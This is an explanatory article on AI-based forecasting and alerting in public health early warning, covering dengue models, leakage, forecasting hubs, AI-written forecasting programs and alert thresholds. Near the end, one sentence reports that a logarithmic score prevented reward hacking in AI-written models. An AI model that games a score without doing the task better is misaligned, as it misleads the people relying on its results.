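# Governing AI decision support in public health early-warning systems

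## What early warning and decision support mean in public health

An early-warning system in public health is the set of data, models, people and procedures that signal a likely health threat in time to act. The threat may be a severe dengue season, a cluster of unexplained pneumonia or a contaminated food supply. Decision support is a narrower term for output, such as a forecast or a ranked list of districts, that informs a decision but leaves it to a named person or body. Early-warning systems long predate artificial intelligence (AI), and some still run on paper forms and telephone calls. Where they use AI, it is mainly to forecast cases and to scan news and social media for mentions of illness.

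A surveillance unit, usually inside a health ministry or a national public health institute, does this work. In its benchmark *Surveillance*, the World Health Organization (WHO) advises governments to designate a national coordinating authority and to appoint responsible staff at regional and local level. Such a unit has two jobs, according to ReliefWeb's summary of an earlier WHO guide. It measures how much disease there is, so that control programmes and money go to the right places, and it detects sudden events that need a rapid response. The second job is early warning. A yearly count of tuberculosis cases can arrive months late and still be useful for the first job, but late figures may be useless for early warning.

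### Two kinds of surveillance

Indicator-based surveillance is the routine collection of structured data, such as weekly case counts. Clinics count the patients who fit a standard case definition and send in the totals on a fixed day. WHO's *Early Warning Alert and Response in Emergencies* (2022), an operational guide for surveillance staff, describes weekly reporting as typical. It makes an exception for diseases so dangerous that a single suspected case warrants a report. A clinic that suspects a viral haemorrhagic fever, such as Ebola, reports it at once.

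Event-based surveillance is the screening of unstructured reports, such as news and rumours, for signs of an outbreak. For example, a health volunteer might phone about several adults in one village with the same severe symptoms, or a local paper might run a story about dying poultry. Nobody has checked these reports against a case definition, so staff first remove duplicates and irrelevant items. This kind of surveillance can detect threats that the weekly reporting form doesn't cover, but it also produces many more false leads. The International Health Regulations, the binding agreement under which countries report outbreaks to WHO, call for both event-based and indicator-based surveillance.

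The WHO guide describes two emergencies with very different volumes of signals. After Cyclone Winston in Fiji, a system that took reports only from health workers produced 325 signals in a year, and 286 of them (88%) proved serious enough to count as alerts. During an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, signals came from clinics, the community and active searches for cases, at a mean of 280 a day over two years, and staff had to investigate each one. About 16% of the 195,601 signals turned out to be suspected cases, and 804 (about 0.4%) were eventually classed as confirmed or probable Ebola. The difference in sources explains only part of the gap between 88% and 16%, because staff in an Ebola epidemic have to follow up even weak leads.

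### From data to response

A warning passes through six steps: data, forecast, alert, review, decision and response. The forecast is an estimate of future cases or risk, ideally with a stated uncertainty. Many systems have no forecast and compare this week's count with a limit. An alert goes out when a forecast or an observation crosses a chosen threshold. The WHO guide instead calls the crossed threshold a "signal" and keeps "alert" for a threat that staff have already verified, assessed and found to need action. The guide notes that the Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response strategy uses "alert" for the first sign, which is closer to the meaning here.

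During review, people check whether an alert reflects a real event and what risk it poses. Under the WHO guide, they first verify the alert, ideally within 24 hours of the report, by asking what happened and how good the information is. They then confirm it, discard it or keep monitoring it. After confirming it, they have 48 hours to do a risk assessment, which should take about an hour and covers the hazard, the people exposed and the local context. The guide assigns this work to trained district staff, who can find the source of a report quickly and know what to ask. They also log why they discarded a signal. The steps after review vary slightly between manuals. WHO's *Early Warning and Response to Outbreaks and other Public Health Events*, written for South-East Asia, counts communication as a separate step.

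In a hypothetical district of half a million people, a dengue officer receives weekly counts from forty clinics on Monday. A model combines them with rainfall, temperature and population figures and forecasts 90 cases for the week starting a month later, with a range from 50 to 160. The district's threshold for that time of year is 70, so an alert appears on the officer's screen. The officer makes phone calls to check it. One clinic has entered three weeks of late forms under a single date, which explains part of the rise. But the hospital laboratory has had eleven positive tests from two neighbourhoods by the river, where the water supply failed last month and families now store water in open drums, in which the mosquito breeds easily. The model has no data on water cuts. By Tuesday afternoon the officer has logged the clinic's error and advised the district health director to act in those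 two neighbourhoods only. The director, who controls the budget, sends spray teams and inspectors there on Thursday, asks the hospital to prepare beds and holds back a public warning until the next counts arrive.

### Decisions about whole populations

The director in this example could choose from several measures, and the consequences of a mistake differ between them. Extra testing takes few resources and improves the next forecast even if the alert was false. Spraying uses insecticide and staff time that another neighbourhood may need. Vaccine sent to one district is no longer available to the next, and a hospital that clears beds for a surge postpones operations for patients unconnected to the outbreak. A public warning is easy to issue, but officials cannot take it back, and people who have heard a false one may ignore the next.

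These decisions also differ from a doctor's decision about one patient. In an example in the WHO guide, five children have fever and rash, and one of them tests positive for measles. A doctor treats the five, but the district team has to think about their nine young siblings and another 35 children in neighbouring households who may have been exposed, none of whom is known to be ill. Only 35% of children under five there have had the measles vaccine, and the last outbreak was seven years ago.

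A doctor can examine the patient, ask for consent and see within days whether the treatment works. A health official acts mostly on people who are well, relies on figures about groups, and cannot ask every resident for consent before a truck sprays the street. If the outbreak never comes, the official may not find out whether the measure prevented it or the alert was wrong.

### Why agencies want AI, and how widely they use it

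Agencies want AI because they have more data than staff can read and because warnings come too late. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) touched on both problems when it gathered public health institutes in Stockholm in May 2026. ECDC's *Strengthening public health intelligence through data analytics and artificial intelligence* presents large and diverse data sources as an opportunity, more efficient early detection as the aim, and responsible use of AI as a condition.

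Early-warning systems can provide earlier warning in at least some places. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people*, a paper on the ethics of surveillance, cites a system that combined several data streams and gave warnings a median of 9.3 days before official confirmation (its lead time). The system flagged 83.3% of real high-risk periods (its sensitivity), and 76.9% of its alerts were right (its positive predictive value), so nearly one alert in four was wrong. The paper cautions against expecting the same figures elsewhere, because performance depends on the disease, the completeness of the data and local reporting habits.

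It is harder to establish how widely agencies use such tools. *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* (Villanueva-Miranda, Xiao and Xie, 2025) reviews 67 studies, all in English, from 2018 onward and found through a single database. The studies apply machine learning and language processing to sources such as case reports, weather, search queries and wastewater, and the main benefits they report are earlier detection and better prediction. The review also finds that technical, practical and ethical barriers still limit general use. Data are often incomplete or biased, many models produce output without a clear explanation, and agencies struggle to connect new software to their existing systems.

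The review surveys the literature rather than counting working systems, and many of its 67 items are themselves reviews or proposals. The list includes an editorial and a model of heart-disease risk, which fit the stated selection criteria poorly, and the reported numbers of assessed and excluded papers would leave 74 studies, not 67. The evidence for the review's best-known success story is also weaker than the text suggests. The text credits BlueDot, a Canadian commercial platform, with detecting COVID-19 before official reports appeared, but the review's own comparison of systems dates that detection to 31 December 2019, the day of WHO's declaration. HealthMap, which monitors news and other web sources, picked up signals one day before China's official acknowledgement.

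WHO provides better evidence of everyday use. Its Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence, set up in 2021 with German government support, runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which uses AI to scan thousands of public sources a day. When WHO launched version 2.0 in October 2025, more than 110 member states were using the system, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. A year later, it had more than 125 member states and a community of more than 4,000 experts, according to the WHO announcement in allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026). These figures don't show how often an EIOS finding changed a decision.

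That announcement accompanied the Hub's new strategy, *Public health intelligence for a safer world* (2026), which runs to 2030. Besides EIOS, the strategy covers genetic sequencing of pathogens, a network of more than 2,000 modelling and data experts, support for national surveillance in over 83 countries, and a new programme for secure data systems and the responsible adoption of AI. Its main goal is that by 2030 every country can detect and understand an emerging health threat within 24 hours of its appearance (WHO, 2026).

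This is very short by the standards of WHO's own guidance. The 2022 guide allows 24 hours for verification and another 48 for the risk assessment, counted only from when someone makes a report. Unless "understand" means something less than a risk assessment, a country that used all the time the guide allows would miss the goal by at least two days. Agencies can meet the goal by paying for more reviewers or by shortening the review, and software makes the shorter review look cheaper.

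### Three arrangements of human and machine

The importance of a shorter review depends on what the software is allowed to do without a person. There are three possible arrangements, and one way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the responsible officer is off sick.

When a system informs a person, nothing happens until someone acts on the information. EPIWATCH, which searches public sources for outbreak reports, works roughly this way. According to Villanueva-Miranda and colleagues, its software sorts the articles, judging their relevance with 88.2% accuracy, and people review the results.

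If a system acts unless a person stops it, the action goes ahead even when the responsible officer is off sick. For example, a district might set its software to text every clinic at six in the evening unless the officer cancels the message. A pre-agreed trigger is a rule that releases money or starts an action when a figure crosses a set threshold. It works the same way if an official can veto it.

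A system that acts alone works the same whether or not an officer is present. HealthMap collects, classifies and maps reports automatically. *Integrated Deep Learning Surveillance of Unknown Pathogens with Pandemic Potential* describes a more ambitious design. Its model reads the text of chest-scan reports inside a hospital's information system and applies the national rule for clusters of linked cases by itself. In the study, it flagged 89.8% of high-risk cases and left 97.0% of the others unflagged.

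Both systems act on their own up to issuing an alert, but neither sends out a spray team. How much the software does alone is therefore best judged step by step. An agency may reasonably let software publish a map without approval and text clinics unless an officer objects, yet still require a director's signature before anyone sprays.

Written policy usually keeps the person in charge, and Villanueva-Miranda and colleagues also conclude that AI should support human decisions, not replace them. Practice can drift away from this without a change in the rules or a deliberate decision. One reviewer with 280 signals to clear in an eight-hour day would have less than two minutes for each. Under that pressure, and given automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), the reviewer may come to approve whatever is on the screen. A system meant to inform a person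 would then have become one that acts unless a person stops it.

Human oversight here means people's practical ability to understand, question, override and stop a system. The imagined dengue officer had this ability because the clinics answered the telephone, there was a day and a half to make the calls, and the director would have listened to advice against spraying. Without those conditions, the signed paperwork would have looked the same even though the officer lacked that ability.

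## How health, weather and population data become a risk forecast

A dengue forecast usually starts from a table in which each row covers one place during one period. One column holds the reported cases, and the others hold conditions that may help to predict them, such as rainfall. For *AI-based prediction of dengue incidence using climatic, environmental, and socio-demographic factors* (2026), Satoto, Pascawati and colleagues built such a table for Indonesia's Special Region of Yogyakarta. It has 360 rows, one per month for each of five districts from 2017 to 2022. Dengue occurs there all year and peaks between February and April, during the monsoon. The researchers present their model as a proof of concept, but a surveillance unit building a working system would follow much the same steps.

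### From records to predictors

The local health authority supplied the case counts, which combine ordinary dengue fever with the severe haemorrhagic form. The national weather agency supplied data on temperature, humidity, air pressure, wind and rainfall, and the land use and population density data came from official statistics.

These sources differ in how finely they divide space and time. The researchers averaged the weather over three stations in one district and gave all five districts the same values. The weather columns can therefore help explain why March had more cases than August, but not why one district had more cases than its neighbour in the same month. The land-use figures are annual, so each one appears in twelve consecutive rows. Built-up area takes at most 30 different values in the whole table, and a model may mainly use it to tell the districts apart.

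Rain takes weeks to lead to dengue cases. It collects in containers, where mosquito eggs hatch and larvae grow into adults. A mosquito then has to bite an infected person, and the virus has to develop inside it before it can infect someone else. That person falls ill some days later and then goes to a clinic. A model can allow for this delay with a lagged predictor, a value from an earlier period. The row for March includes rainfall from February (lag 1), January (lag 2) and December (lag 3). In Yogyakarta, the previous month's rainfall had the strongest correlation with cases, at 0.247 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.223 at lag 2 and 0.188 for rain in the same month. Lagged predictors are also practical because the agency already has the figures when it makes the forecast.

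Before fitting a model, researchers fill gaps, put the columns on a common scale and limit extreme values. Each of these steps relies on a figure calculated from the data, such as a median. If the calculation includes the period reserved for testing, information about that period reaches the model in advance and makes the test too easy. Forecasters call this leakage. For example, if 2022 is the test year, filling a gap in 2019 with a median for 2017 to 2022 uses test data. Satoto and colleagues avoided leakage by calculating every such figure from the 300 rows for 2017 to 2021, applying the results unchanged to 2022, and using that year's 60 rows only for the final test.

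### How a random forest makes a forecast

The Yogyakarta model is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a row of data, such as whether last month's rainfall was above 200 mm or whether the mean temperature was above 27°C. The answers lead to a group of similar district-months from the training data, and the tree's forecast is the average number of cases in that group. The software chooses the questions by trying many possible ones and keeping those that reduce the error most.

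A single tree tends to follow its training rows too closely, so changing a few rows can produce quite different questions. A random forest reduces this problem by growing each tree on a different random sample of the rows and choosing each question from a random subset of the columns. Averaging the trees' predictions cancels out many of their individual errors. The Yogyakarta forest has 500 trees, each with up to ten questions in a row.

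Every forecast from this method is an average of past case counts, so it cannot exceed the highest count in the training data. The method therefore could not forecast an outbreak larger than any between 2017 and 2021, whatever the weather. The researchers also replaced extreme values with less extreme ones before training. The paper describes this step for all data, and if that included the case counts, it lowered the maximum possible forecast further.

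### What the accuracy figures measure

The study's main measure is R², which compares the model's squared errors with those of a forecaster who gives the average of the test data every time:

R² = 1 − Σ(observed − forecast)² / Σ(observed − average)²

A value of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means a forecast no better than predicting the average. The forest reached 0.86 on the 2022 data, compared with 0.64 for a simpler regression model that gives each predictor one fixed effect. The forest's mean absolute error was 3.84 cases per district and month, compared with 6.22 for the regression. Its root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, was 5.72, compared with 9.48.

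The forest may have outperformed the regression partly because of its inputs. The previous month's rainfall was the forest's most important predictor, but rainfall is not among the seven predictors in the regression's published estimates. If those estimates come from the regression that produced the 0.64, the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the forest method itself.

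Variable importance measures how much the splits on each predictor reduced the error across all the trees. The previous month's rainfall accounted for 25.8% of the total reduction, mean temperature for 21.4%, humidity for 13.2%, built-up area for 10.6% and population density for 8.9%. The researchers point out that these shares describe the model, not the causes of dengue. The shares are also hard to reconcile with the methods section, which lists fourteen predictors. Only nine shares are published, yet they add up to exactly 100%, and one of the nine, flooded vegetation, is not on the list.

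The forest also gives a 95% interval for each forecast, and if these are well calibrated, 95% of the observed counts should fall inside them. In the test, 91% did, and the intervals were 11.3 cases wide on average. That is about five misses in 60 rows instead of the expected three, and even a perfectly calibrated model would miss five or more nearly one time in five. The larger concern is that the forecasts, which matched the observations well in months with low or moderate counts, were too low at outbreak peaks. The intervals offer limited protection at the peaks because they come from the spread of the individual trees' predictions, and no tree can predict a count above the highest in the training data.

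### What the figures leave out

Satoto and colleagues mention naive forecasts, such as "the same as last month" or "the usual number for this month", but leave comparing the forest with them outside the study's scope. Without that comparison, the R² of 0.86 is hard to interpret. Dengue counts often change slowly, and R² pools five districts of different sizes, so a forecaster who knew only each district's usual seasonal pattern might also score well. The forest's predictors don't include past case counts, so its forecasts cannot reflect an outbreak already under way, whereas a "same as last month" forecast does. The naive forecast might even have been more accurate than the forest.

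Other researchers have compared dengue forecasts with simple baselines. Mills, Falconi-Agapito and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics*, used "next month equals this month" as the baseline for 14 provinces in northern Peru. They also tested their models month by month from 2018 to 2021, each time training only on earlier data. *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* compares a forecasting system already in use with random draws from past counts and with the average for each calendar month.

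A second problem is the timing of the weather data. The study lagged only rainfall, so the forest uses temperature and humidity from about the same time as the cases. An official forecasting March cases at the end of February doesn't yet have March's temperature or humidity. The researchers acknowledge this when they call the model a hybrid of forecasting and nowcasting (estimating the present). To use it a month ahead, an agency would have to enter forecast temperature and humidity, which have their own errors. These two variables make up more than a third of the total importance, so the published accuracy is probably a best case.

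The test also covers only one province and one year, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that the model works elsewhere. Most models in the field have the same limitation. *Predicting dengue where surveillance is weak* (Hashi, Aadam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 99 dengue models, of which only 5.2% reported a test on outside data.

The table omits some likely causes of change. Dengue has four serotypes, and infection with one gives lasting immunity only to that one, so a change in the dominant serotype can put many people at risk again. All four circulate in Yogyakarta, but the model has no data on them. In *Climate variation and serotype competition drive dengue outbreak dynamics in Singapore*, adding serotype and climate data improved the predictions. A randomised trial in Yogyakarta City also released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that hinders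 dengue transmission, but the table has no column for the releases.

Two p-values in the paper's correlation table also look too small for its 300 training rows. The table gives a correlation of −0.107 between wind speed and cases, with a p-value below 0.001. The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong by chance if there were none. The usual test statistic for a correlation r in n rows is t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)), which here gives −1.86 and a p-value of about 0.06. For air pressure, the table reports a correlation of 0.041 with a p-value below 0.01, but the same test gives about 0.48. A correlation that weak would need almost 4,000 rows to reach a p-value of 0.01. Even 0.06 overstates the evidence for wind speed, because all five districts share the same weather and the 300 rows contain only 60 separate wind readings.

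The researchers may have calculated these values from a more detailed table, perhaps with weekly or sub-district records. The regression's AIC, a measure of fit that grows with the number of rows, also suggests this, because at 14,918 it is several times what 300 monthly counts of this size would normally produce. The researchers did not use the p-values to choose the forest's predictors, so the forecasts may be unaffected. But the data are not public, so outsiders cannot check which table was used for the other results.

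### Other climate-based dengue models

Rahman, Amrin and Shiddik (2025), in *Dengue Early Warning System and Outbreak Prediction Tool in Bangladesh*, used 22 country-level predictors, including weather, national income and waste collection. They trained three tree-based models on data from 2000 to 2018 and tested them on data from 2019 to 2021. LightGBM, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, performed best. With weather predictors alone, its average percentage error in the test was 9.1%, compared with 16.2% for a random forest.

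These numbers deserve more caution than those from Yogyakarta. The researchers filled in missing values before they separated the test years, the kind of leakage that Satoto and colleagues avoided, and they report no naive forecast either. The scale of the errors is also unclear. The model's mean absolute error of 0.28 cannot be in cases, because monthly cases in the data range from 0 to 52,636. If the scale is logarithmic, an error of 9.1% in a month with 10,000 cases could mean a forecast of about 4,300 or 23,000.

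The two studies also differ on which predictors matter. Minimum temperature was the most important weather variable in Bangladesh, ahead of rainfall. Population density and agricultural land ranked highest in the other two groups of predictors, but both are annual national figures. A series that rises over the years can appear to explain growth in dengue that has another cause. Health officials should therefore be wary of using an importance ranking to choose control measures.

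*Forecasting and Early Warning Systems for Dengue Outbreaks* (Costa, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 publications on dengue prediction, three of them reviews themselves. Twelve used weather or climate data, and ten used case data or similar records. The review rates random forests and LSTM networks (neural networks for sequences) as the best performers, but it bases this on how often each came out ahead in studies that used different data and tests. In one Sri Lankan study in the review, a classical time-series model beat both a neural network and a tree-based method. Hashi and colleagues describe a similar result from Vietnam, where a regression model forecast weekly cases better than an LSTM, which also had trouble with short-term peaks.

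### Comparing many models on the same task

Forecasting hubs allow fairer comparisons. Many teams forecast the same figure in the same format and submit before anyone knows the outcome. The organisers then score the forecasts and usually combine them into an ensemble, such as the median. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs hubs for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) has run one for respiratory illness since 2023. In Brazil, six teams forecast dengue in five states for a 2024 challenge. *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025* (Coelho, 2025) reports 15 teams and 19 models a year later.

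Most hubs use the weighted interval score (WIS), which assesses the stated uncertainty as well as the central forecast. Lower scores are better. An interval's score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten points for each case by which the interval misses. If 180 cases occur, a forecast of 50 to 160 scores 310, with 110 for its width and 200 for missing by 20 cases. A forecast of 20 to 300 contains the outcome but is so wide that it scores 280, only slightly better. A forecast of 150 to 210 scores 60. The WIS averages such scores over several intervals, together with the error of the central forecast.

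No type of model consistently performs best. *Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts* tested models in more than 180 places, including all provinces of Brazil, Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, and found that none was best everywhere, though ensembles were more consistent. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, classical statistical models generally beat machine learning in the earlier seasons, with no consistent difference in recent ones, and ensembles did better overall. BSC's *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks* reports that combining models helped most under extreme conditions such as the 2024 epidemic, when agencies most need good forecasts. These results give health agencies reason to run several models and to distrust claims that one method is generally superior.

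A model's ranking also depends on the measure. Influpaint, an influenza model that uses the same kind of AI as image generators, took part in the CDC's challenge in 2024–25. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), it ranked first of 36 models on the WIS but 11th on the relative WIS, which compares each model's score with that of a reference.

### Forecasting models written by AI

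People wrote the programs for all the models described so far. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, September 2025) describes a Google system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), that writes the program itself. A person supplies data and a measure for scoring programs. A large language model writes a forecasting program, the system runs and scores it, and a search procedure selects which versions to develop further. ERA can also start from a description of someone else's method or combine two methods.

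The researchers used ERA to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. Its average weighted interval score, where lower is better, was 26, against 29 for the CDC hub's ensemble, an improvement of about 11%. But the test was retrospective and used data as they stood on 1 May 2025.

That date mattered a great deal because hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the latest count available to a forecaster in December may be quite wrong. The teams in the hub had to work with those provisional counts, while ERA had the corrected ones. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained Google's forecasts and sorted them by how much the latest count later changed. ERA and the ensemble performed equally where the count changed by no more than 1%, but ERA was 31% better where it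 changed by more than a quarter. Nine of the 1,430 state-week combinations accounted for a fifth of the total gain. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the improvement, though they still find it impressive that ERA matched the ensemble. The careful preprocessing in Yogyakarta would not have prevented this problem, because the corrected records already contain the future information.

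Google then submitted forecasts to the hubs in real time, which makes this kind of leakage impossible. It began with weekly influenza forecasts for every state in November 2025 and later added COVID-19 and RSV. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of AI-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC hub ensembles for all three diseases in the 2025–26 season. Bracher and Funk accept this result and note that the method had by then changed from selecting one model to combining several. CDC (2026) lists Google's influenza ensemble among the models in its February forecasts.

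The biostatistician who runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19 has a conflict of interest, because they co-authored the paper and, as Google Research (2026) discloses, are a consultant on the project. This matters less than it would in a retrospective study, since the teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known. A more important limit is that the evidence comes from one season in a country with weekly hospital data for every state. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) write in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that the techniques are easy to replicate for other countries and diseases, but a good result for US hospital admissions is weak evidence that they can forecast dengue in a district where many clinics report late or not at all.

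Two papers from October 2026 extend the use of general-purpose AI in disease forecasting. In *EpiGuard* (2026), a language model uses the available evidence to choose from a pool of forecasting models for each task. In a case study of the intestinal infection cyclosporiasis, the system forecast the rise in cases before the official outbreak notice, but a single past outbreak cannot show how often it would falsely predict a rise. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reports dengue forecasts for about 2,450 Mexican municipalities, one, three and six months ahead. Its method starts with a model pre-trained on many kinds of time series, then corrects that model's forecasts using numerical summaries of each place. If such methods prove reliable, agencies could produce local forecasts without building a separate model for each district.

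### The choices that remain

Software can now write the forecasting program, but people still have to decide what it should forecast. The number of reported dengue cases, the obvious target, depends partly on who goes to a clinic. Mills and colleagues note that up to 80% of infections cause mild illness or none. Forecasts of hospital admissions are more useful for planning beds. An agency may only want to know whether cases will pass a certain level. The Peruvian study forecast whether monthly incidence would reach 50 or 150 per 100,000 people, and the Yogyakarta researchers turned their forecasts into monthly alerts.

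The choice of inputs affects where the forecast works well. Using one weather series for five districts costs little, but the series will be least accurate where local weather differs most from the weather at the three stations. Hashi and colleagues propose adding Google search data to make up for slow reporting in Somalia. These data could speed up the forecast but would poorly represent people without internet access. Inputs must also keep arriving on time and in the same form for as long as the system runs.

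How far ahead to forecast depends on what the agency intends to do. Half of the 14 publications reviewed by Costa and colleagues include forecasts one week ahead, and only one includes forecasts beyond 12 weeks. A week is enough to call clinics and check stocks, but probably not to recruit and train spray teams. Longer forecasts leave more time but are usually less certain. They also rely more on the usual seasonal pattern, and *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control* found that recent disruptions to that pattern in Vietnam's Mekong Delta made accurate forecasts harder.

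People must also decide which errors matter most. If the score uses raw counts, large outbreaks and populous districts dominate it. Mills and colleagues therefore also scored their forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where forecasting 20 cases instead of 10 is about as bad as forecasting 2,000 instead of 1,000. This gives small districts more weight, but a hospital planner may care more about an error of 1,000 patients. The choice is especially important for AI-written models, because the software that writes them tests many programs against the chosen score. Martinson and colleagues found that a logarithmic score prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without doing the intended task better.

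An agency that considers a missed outbreak worse than a false alarm can build that into the score, for example by penalizing each case of underestimation three times as heavily as each case of overestimation. The best single forecast then shifts from the middle estimate to a higher one, which the true count should exceed only a quarter of the time.

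## How a forecast becomes an alert

A forecast becomes an alert when it exceeds a threshold set by an agency. In the earlier example, the dengue officer received an alert because the model forecast 90 cases and the district's threshold was 70. With a threshold of 100, the same forecast would have produced no alert. Past records can show how often alerts at each threshold would have been right, but not how many false alarms an agency should accept to catch one more outbreak. That depends on what its measures cost, how much harm they prevent and how the agency weighs the two.

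Most systems need two thresholds. One is the outbreak line, the number of cases that makes a month count as high-risk. The other is the alert probability, which is how high the forecast probability of crossing that line must be for the system to issue an alert. *Nonlinear and delayed impacts of climate on dengue risk in Barbados* sets the outbreak line at the 75th percentile of past monthly cases and chooses the alert probability by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate.

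Some systems compare only their central forecast with the outbreak line. This sets a probability threshold of roughly 50%, even though nobody has to choose one, because cases have about that chance of exceeding the line when the central forecast is exactly on it.

### Drawing the outbreak line

Agencies usually derive the outbreak threshold from past case counts, and the result depends heavily on the method. *Setting Dengue Fever Epidemic Thresholds Between 2016 and 2021* applies three standard methods to the same region of Burkina Faso. The highest monthly threshold for intervention was 156 cases per 100,000 people with the 75th percentile, 178 with a moving-average method and 236 with the mean plus two standard deviations. A November with 200 cases per 100,000 would have counted as an epidemic under the first two methods but not the third.

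Puerto Rico's health department wanted to identify dengue epidemics early but with few false alarms. In *Dengue epidemic alert thresholds for surveillance and decision making in Puerto Rico*, Thayer, Marzan-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to decades of weekly case counts and tried several percentiles as the alert threshold. An earlier version of the study, *Dengue epidemic alert thresholds, a tool for surveillance and epidemic detection*, compares the 60th, 75th and 90th percentiles and finds that the 75th agrees best with past classifications of epidemics. According to *Dengue Outbreak and Response*, the 75th percentile corresponds to about one epidemic every four years. The past classifications were themselves judgements about what counted as an epidemic, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the threshold is in the right place. But the threshold proved useful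 in 2024, when cases crossed it in February and the department declared an emergency in March. Cases stayed above it for the rest of the year.

Vietnam declares a dengue outbreak when a province's cases exceed the mean of the past five years by two standard deviations. Officials leave outbreak years out of the calculation, which lowers the threshold. *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam* (Colón-González, Bastos and colleagues, 2021) notes that the choice of years is often arbitrary, and that where there are fewer than ten cases a month, a few extra patients can set off an alarm of little importance to public health.

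A simple safeguard is to require a minimum number of cases. In a study of US travellers who caught dengue abroad, Rysava, Madewell and colleagues combined percentile thresholds with a requirement of more than ten cases in three months. *Proactive, Risk‑Based Thresholds for Dengue Early‑Warning* (2025), which uses data from 114 districts in the Mekong Delta, includes a score that multiplies a case threshold by the probability of exceeding it. A 20% chance of more than 500 cases scores 100, while a 90% chance of more than 50 scores 45, so the less likely but larger outbreak gets priority.

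### Counting right and wrong alerts

With both thresholds fixed, every month falls into one of four groups. The table shows them with approximate numbers for the Yogyakarta dengue model.

| | High-risk month | Low-risk month |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Caught: about 19 | False alarm: about 9 |
| **No alert** | Missed: about 4 | Correctly quiet: about 28 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity = caught / (caught + missed)
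- Specificity = correctly quiet / (correctly quiet + false alarms)
- Positive predictive value = caught / (caught + false alarms)
- Negative predictive value = correctly quiet / (correctly quiet + missed)

Satoto and colleagues counted a month in 2022 as high-risk if cases exceeded the 75th percentile of the district's past counts, and issued alerts one month ahead. They report a sensitivity of 0.82, a specificity of 0.76 and a negative predictive value of 0.86. The positive predictive value was 0.69, so nearly a third of the alerts were false.

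The paper gives only these ratios, so the counts in the table are calculated from them. The first three ratios are consistent only if about 39% of the test months were high-risk, and the table applies that share to the 60 district-months of 2022. No set of whole-number counts adding up to 60 reproduces all four ratios exactly. A total of 55 works, with 18 high-risk months caught, 4 missed, 8 false alarms and 25 months correctly given no alert. The total may be 55 because one month of the year had no month-ahead forecast in any of the five districts.

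The limit on how many cases the random forest can forecast matters less for alerts, because an alert depends only on whether the forecast exceeds the outbreak threshold. If the threshold is 40 cases, a forecast of 60 gives a correct alert even when 100 cases follow.

The lack of a comparison with a simple seasonal rule matters more. The researchers describe one threshold per district, apparently the same all year. If so, an officer could probably have flagged many of the high-risk months from the time of year alone.

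### Why alerts are less reliable where outbreaks are rare

A quarter of past months lie above a 75th percentile by definition, so a test year with 39% was unusually bad. This flatters the positive predictive value, which depends on how common high-risk months are. Bayes' formula gives the relationship, with r as the share of months that are high-risk:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × r) / (sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r))

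The numerator is the share of all months that are high-risk and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are low-risk but flagged by mistake. In 1,000 months of which 100 are high-risk, a system with Yogyakarta's sensitivity and specificity correctly flags 82. It also flags 24% of the other 900, or 216 false alarms, so about 27% of its 298 alerts are correct.

| High-risk months | Alerts per 1,000 months | Correct alerts | Positive predictive value |
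|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 466 | 320 | 69% |
| 25% | 385 | 205 | 53% |
| 10% | 298 | 82 | 27% |
| 5% | 269 | 41 | 15% |

High-risk months are one-fifth as common in the last row as in the second, but the number of alerts falls by less than a third. Where 5% of months are high-risk, the system would need a specificity of about 98%, instead of 76%, to keep 69% of its alerts correct. The negative predictive value rises to about 99%, but a system that never issued an alert would reach 95%.

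The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same elsewhere, which is uncertain. They can also differ within one province. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* warns that models may miss more outbreaks in groups with poor data, and that false alarms send scarce staff to the wrong place. Overall sensitivity could be 82% even if the model detected 90% of high-risk months in well-recorded districts and only 50% in remote ones, provided the well-recorded districts had four-fifths of those months.

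### When acting on a warning is worth the cost

Whether an agency can live with one correct alert in four depends on what it does in response. Suppose a measure costs C and an outbreak, if it comes, would cause a loss L. The measure would avert part of that loss, A. If p is the probability of an outbreak, the expected cost without the measure is pL. With the measure, it is C + p(L − A). Acting is cheaper when C is less than pA, so the rule is:

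Act if p > C / A

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule and usually assume that acting averts the whole loss. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. Answering a cry of "wolf" costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 at $10 an hour, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore raise the alarm whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms could then be false.

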